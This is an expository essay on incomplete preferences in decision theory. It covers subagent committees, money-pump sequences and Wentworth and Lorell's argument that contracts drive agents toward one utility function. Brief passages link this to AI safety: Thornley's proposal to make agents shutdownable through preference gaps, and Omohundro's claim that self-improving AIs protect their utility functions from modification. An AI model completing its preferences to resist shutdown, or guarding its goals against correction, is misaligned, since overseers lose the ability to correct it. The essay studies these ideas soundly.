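# Do agents with preference gaps have reason to complete their own preferences?

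## Preference gaps, and how they can be read as a committee

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, usually assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Together with a few other axioms, completeness lets economists and philosophers describe the agent with a single utility function, which gives every option a number and gives preferred options higher numbers. Many ordinary choices don't fit this assumption well. For example, someone may have a preference gap between a job in teaching and a job in law, so that they prefer neither, even if one of them comes with a slightly higher salary.

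Some writers argue that an agent with preference gaps has reason to remove them, because the gaps lead it to lose things it wants and it would do better by its own standards if it acted on one complete ranking. Others reply that it can avoid the loss and keep the gaps. The dispute matters for AI safety. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training artificial agents to have preference gaps between shorter and longer running times, so that they will not give things up to avoid being shut down. An agent with reason to close its gaps might undo that training.

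### Telling a gap from indifference

Bales, Cohen and Handfield give an example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. You could go bowling or have a picnic, and you don't prefer either one. Then you learn that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. You would rather pay the old fare than the new one, but the rise need not make you prefer bowling.

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent or may have a preference gap. If the agent is indifferent, any improvement or worsening of either option will create a preference. If it has a preference gap, the lack of preference will survive some small improvement or worsening. We can test for the difference by changing one option slightly and asking the agent again. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives an example of each. Adding one bill to either of two pots of ten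 dollar bills settles the choice between them, but an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives formal definitions. X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as well as Y. The agent prefers X to Y when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. It is indifferent when both hold, and it has a gap when neither does. On these definitions alone, the distinction between indifference and a gap makes little practical difference. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference as a gap would make the agent no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap must also remain after some small worsening of one option.

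Some preference gaps are wider than others. Thornley has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips to the mint does not give him a preference, but adding raisins would. The agents he wants to train would have gaps that no improvement, however large, could close.

No single utility function can represent a gap, if equal numbers are to stand for a lack of preference. For the picnic it would have to satisfy three lines:

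u(bowling) = u(picnic at the old fare)  
u(bowling) = u(picnic at the new fare)  
u(picnic at the old fare) > u(picnic at the new fare)

The first two lines make the picnics equal and the third makes them unequal.

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) describes a less demanding "weak" utility function. It must give the higher number to the preferred option wherever the agent has a preference, but its numbers are otherwise unconstrained. For a finite set of options, such a function always exists if the preferences contain no cycle. We can build one by listing the options so that each comes after everything the agent likes less, then numbering them in ascending order. But several rankings fit the agent's preferences. Bowling can go above both picnics, between them or below them, or it can tie with either one. Each of these five rankings is a completion, meaning a ranking without gaps that keeps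 every preference the agent already has. The agent's preferences don't determine which of the five to use.

### A set of utility functions

Economists represent such an agent by keeping several functions at once. The agent prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks it higher. If all of them give X and Y the same number, the agent is indifferent. If one ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher, the agent has a gap. Two functions are enough for the picnic (the numbers are only illustrative):

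| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 5 |
| Picnic, old fare | 8 | 3 |
| Picnic, new fare | 7.9 | 2.9 |

The cheaper picnic scores higher than the more expensive one in both columns, so the agent prefers it. Bowling scores above both picnics in one column and below both in the other, and ten cents is too little to change that. A picnic that scored above 5 in the second column would close the gap.

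The approach goes back to Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which develops a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard expected utility theory that does not assume completeness. One of its theorems was false as printed. Aumann's correction (1964), published under the same title, showed that the theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences, or if one of the other assumptions is strengthened. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok 2004) proves a general result for preferences over lotteries, which are prizes with given probabilities. If such preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, they can be represented by a set of utility functions, each used to calculate the expected utility of a lottery. The prizes must form a compact metric space, a technical condition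 that any finite list of prizes meets.

An example of Aumann's, which Gustafsson retells, applies the representation to lotteries. You prefer cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and you prefer the gamble when coffee is unlikely, but there need be no exact probability at which your preference flips. Suppose two utility functions both assign 0 to coffee and 10 to tea, but one assigns 6 to cocoa and the other assigns 4. The first ranks the gamble above cocoa when the chance of coffee is below 40%, and the second does so when it is below 60%. Between 40% and 60%, the two functions rank the options differently, so you have a preference gap.

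### The committee reading

Wentworth treats each function in the set as a subagent on a committee, which changes what it has only if all its members agree. In his pizza example, one member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms, so the committee will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse. Any preferences without cycles fit some committee of this kind. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members such a committee needs. It is two in the pizza example and can be infinite when there are infinitely many options.

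"Subagent" here is a way of describing preferences. If we add a third function to the table in the picnic example that averages the first two, every preference and every gap stays the same, so a committee of two and a committee of three can describe the same agent. Dubra and colleagues prove that the set of functions is unique in a well-defined sense, but that sense allows additions like this one. We therefore can't tell from the preferences alone how many members the committee has, or whether the agent has separate parts at all.

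The claim that an agent really contains a committee goes further and needs its own evidence. Wentworth was most interested in financial markets, where the evidence is plain because a market consists of traders, each of whom refuses deals that leave him worse off. For human beings, he offers the committee only as a hypothesis about behaviour. This difference matters for any argument in which subagents strike bargains, because columns in a table cannot sign a contract the way traders can.

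### Two rules for choosing across a gap

Preferences with gaps do not fix what the agent does. Two rules are common in the literature.

Under the status-quo rule, the agent keeps what it has unless every subagent accepts the trade. The rule comes from Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986. Bewley's agent has a set of probability distributions in place of subagents, because it is unsure of the odds rather than its aims. It prefers one gamble to another if the first has a higher expected value on every distribution. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent accepts a new alternative only if it prefers that alternative to its present position. He says that inertia is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it.

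Versions of the rule differ on what counts as acceptance. In Wentworth's committee, a trade passes if no member loses by it. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) later changed the rule so that a trade passes only if every member gains. The two versions give different results only when some member is indifferent to the trade.

Maximality is more permissive. It allows the agent to choose any available option unless the agent prefers another available option to it. If several options remain, the agent may pick arbitrarily or toss a coin. On Thornley's definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random.

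Suppose you have already arranged the picnic and a friend proposes bowling. Under the status-quo rule you go on the picnic, and if you had arranged bowling instead, you would go bowling. Maximality permits either activity in both cases, and if you choose by tossing a coin, your earlier arrangements make no difference. The status-quo rule makes behaviour easier to predict, but Thornley objects that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. A diner opening a menu, for instance, does not yet have any of the dishes.

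### Two sequences of trades

Neither rule can hurt the agent in a single choice, but each can over two choices, as a pair of short sequences used in the literature shows. Suppose the agent starts with A and has a preference gap between A and B. Let A+ be a slightly better version of A and A− a slightly worse one, with the gap wide enough that the agent has no preference between B and either of them.

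In the improved-A sequence, someone offers an agent B for A and, if the agent accepts, then offers A+ for B. An agent that applies the status-quo rule to each offer separately turns down the first one, because some subagent ranks B below A. It ends with A, although it could have had A+, which every subagent ranks higher. It has followed a dominated plan, meaning that it prefers the result of another plan that was open to it.

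Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two people sharing a pizza. John vetoes the trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they stay with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni to it. Wentworth had written in 2019 that there was nothing inherently wrong with such an agent, but he retracts that claim in the later post with Lorell.

The worsened-A sequence also opens with an offer of B for A, but the next offer is A− for B. An agent following the status-quo rule is safe here, since it refuses the first offer and keeps A. Maximality, however, permits the trade to B, because B is not worse than A, and then the trade to A−, because A− is not worse than B. An agent that makes both trades has given up A for something it likes less. Gustafsson calls a sequence like this non-forcing, because the agent's preferences never require it to accept, and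 a would-be exploiter may end up only swapping B for A.

With a fair coin at each step the results are as follows:

| Sequence | Status-quo rule | Maximality with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| A for B, then B for A+ | always A | A half the time, B a quarter, A+ a quarter |
| A for B, then B for A− | always A | A half the time, B a quarter, A− a quarter |

So the coin-tosser can also miss the improvement, though the status-quo agent is certain to miss it. Repetition makes the coin-tosser's position worse. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that swaps A for B, pays ten cents to trade B for a better version of B, and then swaps that for A, which leaves it where it began but ten cents poorer. Maximality permits every step, so the agent can lose ten cents each time it repeats the cycle. Bewley had recognized this danger and argued that inertia removes it.

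All these results assume an agent that decides on each offer without considering the next. Bewley's agent would avoid the improved-A trap if it foresaw both offers, because his version of maximality applies to whole plans and the first form of his inertia applies only to surprises. How much such planning can achieve is one of the main points in dispute.

### Three ways to complete preferences

An agent with a complete ranking never trades for something it ranks lower, so even if it is short-sighted, it cannot end the worsened-A sequence with something it ranks below its starting point. In the improved-A sequence, whether the agent gets A+ depends on which completion it adopts. It accepts both trades if it ranks B between A and A+, but if it ranks B below A, it refuses the first offer and misses A+ as before, unless it looks ahead.

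Wentworth and Lorell say that a system with gaps can "contract/precommit/self-modify" its way to more complete preferences, but these are different acts. An agent that self-modifies replaces its preferences with one of their completions. It then has a preference, or a true indifference, wherever it had a gap, and it acts on the new ranking in every later choice.

An agent can also keep its preferences as they are and commit to a plan. Before the worsened-A sequence begins, it might resolve to refuse A− if it has given up A. It still has no preference between B and A−, and could take either if offered that pair without the history. Thornley generalises the resolution into a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. He holds that an agent with this policy keeps its gaps, while his critics suspect that it has effectively closed them.

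A contract among subagents leaves their utility functions unchanged and, at first sight, changes only which trades they will veto. John promises not to veto the trade from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises not to veto the one from anchovy to pepperoni. Each keeps his own tastes, but the pair now acts on a single ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that both can expect to gain from a suitable contract. David has some reason to hesitate, since anchovy is his favourite of the three and he may lose an anchovy pizza he would have kept without the promise.

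## The argument that a committee gains by contracting into one utility function

The argument behind John and David's contract grew out of an older claim about self-improving machines. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement pushes AI systems towards the kind of rational agent that John von Neumann described in his work on the foundations of microeconomics. He added in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

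Omohundro gave his reasoning in a short talk in Memphis in March 2008, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will travel in circles, using up time and energy without improving your position. Rivals can exploit this weakness, so economic competition and natural selection both tend to remove it, but they act only on weaknesses that someone is exploiting now. A machine that can examine and rewrite its own code has reason to look for every weakness and to remove each one if the repair doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that in the limit it would behave as a rational economic agent, one that maximises expected utility. He also remarked that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational, which is close to the committee reading.

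Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. His agent has circular preferences among three Californian cities and pays $50 for each taxi ride, so after three rides it is back where it started and $150 poorer. It can notice the waste and modify itself without knowing any theory of rationality. But Yudkowsky allowed that if an inconsistency never harms the agent, removing it may not be worth even a little computing power. Whether an agent has reason to fill its preference gaps therefore depends largely on whether they harm it.

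Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to Yudkowsky that any behaviour can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) defends a qualified version of this objection. The claim that a committee will come to have a utility function is therefore trivial unless we first specify which outcomes the function ranks, such as pizza toppings.

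### From exploitation to missed gains

The examples with cities involve circular preferences rather than preference gaps. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that a committee with vetoes doesn't need fixing, because nobody can take its money by leading it through a circle of trades. He reasoned that evolution and market competition remove systems that others can exploit, but usually don't select against a system merely because its choices depend on its history. A market's choices depend on its history, since two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer if different traders hold the wealth. Wentworth wrote that traders "will never spontaneously decide to redistribute their wealth" among themselves.

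Nate Soares, also of MIRI, disputed this in a conversation he later wrote up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares 2023). He agreed that a system can be impossible to exploit and still lack a utility function. To have one, it must also take sure gains when it can, and Soares expected any market of sufficiently competent traders to do so.

The two men discussed a market with two traders, Alice and Bob. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, so the market accepts neither. If they accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have the same number of mushrooms as before. Alice could then give Bob one pepper, and each would have gained a pepper.

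Wentworth pointed out that this solution depends on Alice and Bob being able to pay each other on the side. Soares replied with a case in which they can't. Alice and Bob know they will get one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other, the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer arrives, each can expect to gain $499,999.50. Like the later pizza contract, this agreement works because each side gives up a veto before knowing whether it will want to use it.

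By the end of the dialogue, the disagreement had narrowed. Wentworth still thought that many real systems avoid exploitation without taking every sure gain, and joked that no argument would convince the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy on the side. Soares agreed that this describes many existing systems, but his claim was about capable agents that value the resources they would lose by forgoing those gains.

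### The pizza contract

More than a year after that conversation, Thornley entered an early version of his shutdown proposal in a research contest, the AI Alignment Awards. Wentworth then had a stronger reason to work out Soares's objection, and he did so with Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?*. They begin with these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
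| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The two men have to share one pizza. A few times, perhaps three, they can trade their pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they do so only if both prefer the new one. Both rank sausage first and cheese last. Among the other toppings, they agree only that pepperoni is better than mushroom, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, or between anchovy and mushroom.

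Once John gives up his veto on anchovy and David gives up his veto on pepperoni, the pair's ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This contract can be bad for David. If offers of pepperoni for anchovy come up much more often than offers of anchovy for mushroom, he will keep losing his favourite of the middle three and seldom get it back. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for the two men to draw random numbers when they sign, which decide whether John must drop his veto and whether David must drop his. The men choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as they would have without a contract. The only change is that they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both of them like.

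In a smaller case with one trading opportunity, suppose a waiter brings John and David a mushroom pizza or an anchovy pizza, each with probability 0.5. If they have mushroom, he offers with probability 0.4 to exchange it for anchovy. If they have anchovy, he always offers to exchange it for pepperoni.

Without a contract, John vetoes the first exchange and David vetoes the second, so they keep what the waiter brought. Their expected utilities are:

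David: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0  
John: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

Now suppose they sign a contract under which John always drops his veto and David drops his with probability 0.4. They move from mushroom to anchovy with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and from anchovy to pepperoni with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The two flows cancel, so the probability of anchovy stays the same:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
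|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Randomised contract | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Each man gains 0.2. They have to sign before the draw, and the contract has to bind them afterwards, because David expects only 1.9 if he must drop his veto and John expects only 1.3 if David keeps it.

The improvement does not depend on how strongly either man feels about anchovy. If David's utility for anchovy were 300, he would still gain 0.2, because the contract leaves his chance of getting it unchanged. Each man's gain is 0.2 times the difference between his own utilities for pepperoni and mushroom. So nobody has to compare the two men's utilities or decide whose tastes matter more. Both gain as long as both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, which is why Wentworth and Lorell can say that the agent does better by its original preferences.

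### Holding one option fixed

Wentworth and Lorell generalise from pizza to any finite set of options. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers B to A while a third option, C, has no preference relation to either. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. (The letters differ from those in the improved-A sequence, where A+ plays the part of B here and B plays the part of C.)

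The contract adds a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. In the pizza example, p is the chance that John drops his veto and q is the chance that David drops his. Raising p makes the committee end with C more often, because it accepts more trades from A to C. Raising q makes it end with C less often, because it accepts more trades from C to B. The frequency of C changes continuously with both p and q. Wentworth and Lorell want values of p and q, not both zero, that leave this frequency unchanged.

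To find them, they first set both probabilities to 1 and look at what happens to C:

- If C is now more frequent than it was without a contract, they keep q at 1 and lower p. When p reaches 0, the committee accepts no extra trades into C and still accepts the extra trades out of it, so C is less frequent than at the start. Somewhere in between, its frequency must equal the original one.
- If C is less frequent, they keep p at 1 and lower q. When q reaches 0, the committee accepts the extra trades into C but none of the extra trades out of it, so C is more frequent than at the start. Again, some value in between restores the original frequency.

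Both cases use the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous quantity cannot get from one side of a value to the other without passing through it. If C's frequency is already unchanged when both probabilities are 1, neither needs adjusting. The waiter example is an instance of the second case. With both vetoes gone, the probability of anchovy falls to 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. Keeping p at 1, we solve 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5q = 0.5 and get q = 0.4.

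The probabilities of all the options must add up to 1, so if those of C and every other option stay the same, B gains whatever probability A loses. With more options, though, the other probabilities may change too. A committee that has moved from mushroom to pepperoni may then face different trades, and so may end up with sausage more or less often. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this problem, but they expect the later changes to be improvements as well, once each option's value includes the trades it makes possible.

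The proof also assumes that every trade has some chance of being offered, as the authors note in a comment under the post. If the waiter never offered anchovy for mushroom, for instance, John would have nothing to give David in return for pepperoni. Irreversible trades raise a similar difficulty.

Strong incompleteness does not by itself guarantee a gain, because the committee also has to face a suitable set of offers. The waiter example meets this condition because John and David sometimes start with anchovy. Suppose they always start with mushroom and the waiter always offers anchovy. If they accept, he offers pepperoni with probability 0.25. Without a contract they never have anchovy, and the only way to keep its frequency at zero is for John to keep vetoing the switch from mushroom to anchovy. John would not want to drop this veto even if David always accepted the pepperoni, since he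 could then expect only 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, and a mushroom pizza is worth 2 to him. The pair could still add a preference for pepperoni over anchovy, but they would gain nothing because they would never act on it.

### Preferences without strong incompleteness

The other half of the argument is about preferences that are not strongly incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a utility function can represent these preferences if it is allowed to assign equal numbers to options between which the agent has no preference.

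The procedure starts with each option in a set of its own. It then merges any two sets if the agent has no preference between any member of one and any member of the other, and repeats this until no more merges are possible. At the end, the agent has no preferences within a set, but for any two sets, it prefers some member of one to some member of the other.

Suppose s is in one set, t is in another, and the agent prefers s to t. Let s′ be another member of the first set. The agent has no preference between s and s′. If it also had no preference between s′ and t, its preferences would be strongly incomplete, because s′ would be unrelated to both s and t even though the agent prefers s to t. So it must have a preference between s′ and t.

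That preference must favour s′. If the agent preferred t to s′, then, since it prefers s to t, it would also prefer s to s′, but it has no preferences between members of the same set. The same reasoning applies to any other member of the second set, so the agent prefers everything in the first set to everything in the second.

Since this holds for every pair of sets, and the preferences contain no cycle, the sets form a single order from worst to best. If we number them in that order and give each option the number of its set, we get an ordinary utility function in which a tie means the agent has no preference.

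Wentworth's own pizza example from 2019 is of this kind. Its four options are plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and a pizza with both toppings. The committee has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, but it prefers either one to plain cheese and prefers the pizza with both to either one. A utility function that assigns 0 to plain cheese, 1 to each single topping and 2 to the pizza with both matches all of these preferences. A utility maximiser might swap pepperoni for mushroom and back, whereas the committee refuses both swaps. Wentworth and Lorell think this difference has no practical importance. A utility maximiser that required a small payment to trade would also refuse both swaps.

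The two agents differ again if we add a fifth option, a mushroom pizza plus a dollar. Suppose the member who cares about pepperoni still refuses to give it up for mushroom plus a dollar. The committee prefers mushroom with the dollar to mushroom without it, but has no preference between pepperoni and either one, so its preferences are now strongly incomplete. Every gap survives some small change to one of the options, so adding the changed option to the list makes the preferences strongly incomplete. The preferences that the proof turns into a utility function have no gaps except those that no option on the list reveals.

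### Why gaps would be unstable

Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a committee's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract improves its prospects by every member's ranking, so the members have an incentive to sign it. If the preferences are not strongly incomplete, the committee already acts on a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, and that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable once contracts are possible.

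A committee with many options may have strongly incomplete preferences in several places, and a contract that removes the incompleteness in one place may leave it in others. Wentworth and Lorell therefore consider a contract that no other contract could improve on for every member. Suppose one possible result of its random draw left the committee with strongly incomplete preferences. The members could then all do better by adding a clause for that result, which contradicts the assumption that no better contract existed. Such a contract must therefore remove strong incompleteness whatever the result of the draw.

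This step assumes that the members can write any contract and that the set of possible outcomes is compact, which here rules out an endless series of better and better contracts with no best one. It also relies on the earlier claim that strong incompleteness always leaves room for a gain, so it fails for the pair that always starts with mushroom. For them, John can keep his veto without the committee following a dominated plan.

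Even where the step works, it does not determine which utility function the committee will end up with. Several contracts may have no alternative that is better for everyone, and David will like some of them more than John does. Wentworth and Lorell treat the choice as a bargaining problem and say that only a breakdown in bargaining would leave the committee with a dominated result. Soares had already conceded in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* that the traders' utility functions cannot settle such a choice on their own, because the scale of each function is arbitrary. He thought we would also need to know what each trader considers fair.

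One commenter on the post objected that the randomised contract can still miss sure gains. In the commenter's example, the committee is offered only C for A and B for C, and the second offer comes three times as often. To balance the two flows, the committee always accepts C for A but adds the preference for B over C with a probability of one third. If one offer of each kind then arrives, the committee moves from A to C and, two times out of three, refuses to go on to B, even though it could have had B for certain by accepting both trades.

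The reply was that the post uses this contract only to prove that some improvement exists and never presented it as the best one. If an improvement exists, a committee that keeps its strongly incomplete preferences is following a dominated plan. This answers the objection, because the final step depends only on the existence of a better contract. But it also means that the frequencies in the proof do not predict what a real committee would sign, because a committee that could do better with another contract would have no reason to hold C's frequency fixed.

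### Limits that Wentworth and Lorell admit

Wentworth and Lorell offer their argument as an intuitive sketch and hope someone else will make it more rigorous and general. One problem they list is that the pizza example ignores instrumental value, meaning what an option is worth because of what it can later be traded for. In the example, each offer is a new pizza in exchange for whatever John and David have, so their current pizza does not affect which offers they get. Suppose instead that each offer specifies both the pizza they would get and the pizza they must give up. If many vegetarians have sausage pizzas that they want to exchange for mushroom, a mushroom pizza's instrumental value is higher than its utility, and John and David should be glad to get one even though neither much wants to eat it.

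Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing each man's utilities with instrumental values and running the argument again. But instrumental values change. A mushroom pizza loses value as the time left for trading runs out, or if John and David learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract that fixed one ranking of the toppings at the start could soon be out of date. Wentworth and Lorell therefore think the two men would probably have to commit to a policy for what to accept at each time and after each piece of news. The men would also need to agree about which offers are likely, since the right probability of dropping a veto depends on that.

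Another problem is that John and David consider every offer that might come when they sign the contract, but once trading starts, each of them compares only the pizza they have with the one being offered. Wentworth and Lorell call this combination "really weird" and suggest two ways to make sense of it.

The first is that someone or something other than the agent looks ahead. A designer might choose a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, or evolution or a training algorithm might shape them. This is plausible for AI systems, but it changes the conclusion. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* distinguishes an agent's own incentive to reform its preferences from the incentives that act on the process that produces the agent. If only the designer looks ahead, the designer has a reason to complete the agent's preferences, but the agent itself may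 have none. A designer who wanted the gaps, as Thornley does, could leave them in.

The second way is to let John and David look ahead while they trade, by using instrumental values throughout. They may still need the contract. Suppose they have mushroom, and John knows that the waiter will offer anchovy and then pepperoni, and that David will veto the move from anchovy to pepperoni. Accepting anchovy would leave John with his least favorite of the three toppings, so he still vetoes it, and they keep mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

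## What a unanimous committee would and would not accept

To decide whether to sign a contract, John and David have to compare their expected utilities with and without it. A policy is a full plan for which trades to accept, including any random draws the two men agree to make. If we know how likely each offer is, we can calculate the expected utility of any policy for each subagent. In the waiter example, David's expected utility is 2.0 and John's is 1.5 when both keep their vetoes. Keeping both vetoes is their default, the policy they follow if they sign nothing.

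The committee judges policies by the rule it uses for pizzas, so it prefers a new policy to the default if no number on the list falls and at least one rises. If Vᵢ stands for the expected utility of subagent i, it prefers policy π to the default d exactly when

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(d) for every i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(d) for at least one i.

A policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other available policy passes this test against it. When the default is efficient, any policy that changes the numbers must lower at least one of them, and the subagent whose number falls will refuse. The pair who always start with mushroom have an efficient default. Planning trades in advance can make an agent's default efficient too.

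When the default is inefficient, the committee would by definition accept some other policy, so it has a reason to change what it does. But that policy may not follow a fixed ranking of the toppings.

### Three rankings that someone refuses

As before, the waiter brings mushroom or anchovy with equal probability. He offers to swap mushroom for anchovy 40% of the time and always offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose John and David consider replacing their vetoes with a single ranking without ties. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so any completion must keep pepperoni above mushroom. Anchovy can go between the two, above both or below both.

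With anchovy in the middle, the pair accept every trade. They end with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 20% and pepperoni 50%, so the expected utilities are:

David: 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9  
John: 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.3

The plain contract produces this ranking, which removes both vetoes. John would be delighted, but David would refuse because he would drop from 2.0 to 1.9.

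If they rank anchovy first, they agree to trade mushroom for anchovy and then never trade anchovy away. They end up with it 70% of the time, which is good for David and bad for John. If they rank anchovy last, they refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy and always trade anchovy for pepperoni, so David never gets his favorite.

| Policy | David | John | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (both vetoes) | 2.0 | 1.5 | |
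| Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | 1.9 | 2.3 | David |
| Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | 2.4 | 1.3 | John |
| Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | 1.5 | 2.5 | David |

So the committee rejects every strict completion of its own preferences, even though its default is inefficient. It only narrowly rejects the first ranking. If the waiter offered anchovy for mushroom 50% of the time instead of 40%, David would expect exactly 2.0 from that ranking and John would expect 2.25, so the committee would accept it. With these utilities and equal chances of starting with either pizza, the committee accepts the first ranking whenever neither offer is more than twice as likely as the other.

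### The lottery that passes

Now let John drop his veto for certain while David drops his with probability q. The pair are in effect drawing lots between the first ranking in the table and the second. Their expected utilities are

David: 2.4 − 0.5q  
John: 1.3 + q

David does at least as well as the default if q is no more than 0.8, and John does if q is at least 0.2, so a unanimous committee would accept any q from 0.2 to 0.8. David gets the whole gain at 0.2, where he expects 2.3, and John gets it at 0.8, where he expects 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell's randomised contract sets q at 0.4, which gives David 2.2 and John 1.7.

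John could also drop his veto with some probability p below 1. Such a contract passes if q is between 0.2 and 0.8 times p, but it wastes part of the gain. For example, if p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, each man gains only 0.1, and doubling both probabilities would double each man's gain. The two men would therefore raise both probabilities until John's reached 1.

Every policy on this list uses a random draw. If neither man randomises, the pair either accepts or refuses each of the two trades, which gives only the four policies in the table.

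### What the agreed policies maximise

We can draw each policy as a point on a graph, with David's expected utility on the horizontal axis and John's on the vertical axis. The four policies in the table are the corners of a parallelogram. Because the men can draw lots between policies, they can also reach every point inside it. The set of reachable points is therefore convex: it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

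For any efficient point in such a set, we can find weights for the subagents, none of them negative, such that no reachable point has a higher weighted sum of expected utilities. *Proof of fungibility theorem*, a short mathematical appendix, starts with the region of all points at least as good for every subagent as the chosen one. If the chosen point is efficient, nothing else in that region is reachable. The region and the reachable set are both convex, so by the supporting-hyperplane theorem we can draw a straight line through the chosen point that separates them (or a plane or its counterpart, if there are more than two subagents). The slope of the line gives the weights. They cannot be negative, because the region of better points extends upwards and to the right without limit and has to stay on its own side of the line.

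Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove the same result for two parties who jointly commission a robot or other agent to act for them over many steps. They call it the Polytope Lemma and assume, as John and David do, that the agent can choose between policies by a lottery at the start. A policy that maximises a weighted sum is also efficient if every weight is positive. This can fail if John's weight is zero, because the sum then can't distinguish between two policies that David likes equally, even if John prefers one.

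In the pizza example, the policies that pass and waste nothing are on the edge between the second and third rows of the table. Moving along that edge costs David 0.5 for every 1.0 that John gains. The weighted sum stays constant along it only if David's utility counts twice as much as John's, so the weights are 2/3 for David and 1/3 for John. Multiplying both by three to avoid fractions, we get these scores for the toppings:

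Mushroom: 2 × 1 + 2 = 4  
Pepperoni: 2 × 2 + 3 = 7  
Anchovy: 2 × 3 + 1 = 7

Pepperoni and anchovy must get exactly the same score, because the agreed policy sometimes accepts pepperoni in exchange for anchovy and sometimes refuses it, and an agent that maximises expected utility can do both only if it is indifferent between them. On this scale, the default has an expected score of 5.5 and the agreed policies have 6.1.

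But these scores alone are not enough to reconstruct the agreement. A maximiser with this utility function may always refuse pepperoni for anchovy, which leaves John with 1.3, or always accept it, which leaves David with 1.9, since it gets 6.1 either way. The agreement also has to specify q, which the utility function does not determine.

The weights also don't mean that David matters twice as much. Doubling all his utilities would leave his preferences unchanged, and equal weights would then describe the same policies.

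### Where Harsanyi's theorem helps, and where it does not

The economist John Harsanyi published a better-known argument for weighted sums in 1955. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give an exact statement of it. Suppose that each individual, and also the group as a whole, has complete preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Suppose too that whenever every individual likes one lottery at least as well as another, the group does as well. Then the group's utility function must have the form

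u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

where the θs are weights, none of them negative, and γ is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

This conclusion is stronger than the one we got from the graph, because the same weights apply to every choice the group could face. But we can't use it to show that a committee should complete its preferences, since it assumes that the group's preferences are already complete.

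Danan and colleagues drop that assumption and show that, under a technical condition, a set of weighted sums can represent the preferences of a group that respects unanimity. The set may have many members even if every individual's preferences are complete. At one extreme, the group likes one lottery at least as well as another only when every individual does. John and David's committee is like this before they sign anything. It satisfies Harsanyi's unanimity condition but has preference gaps.

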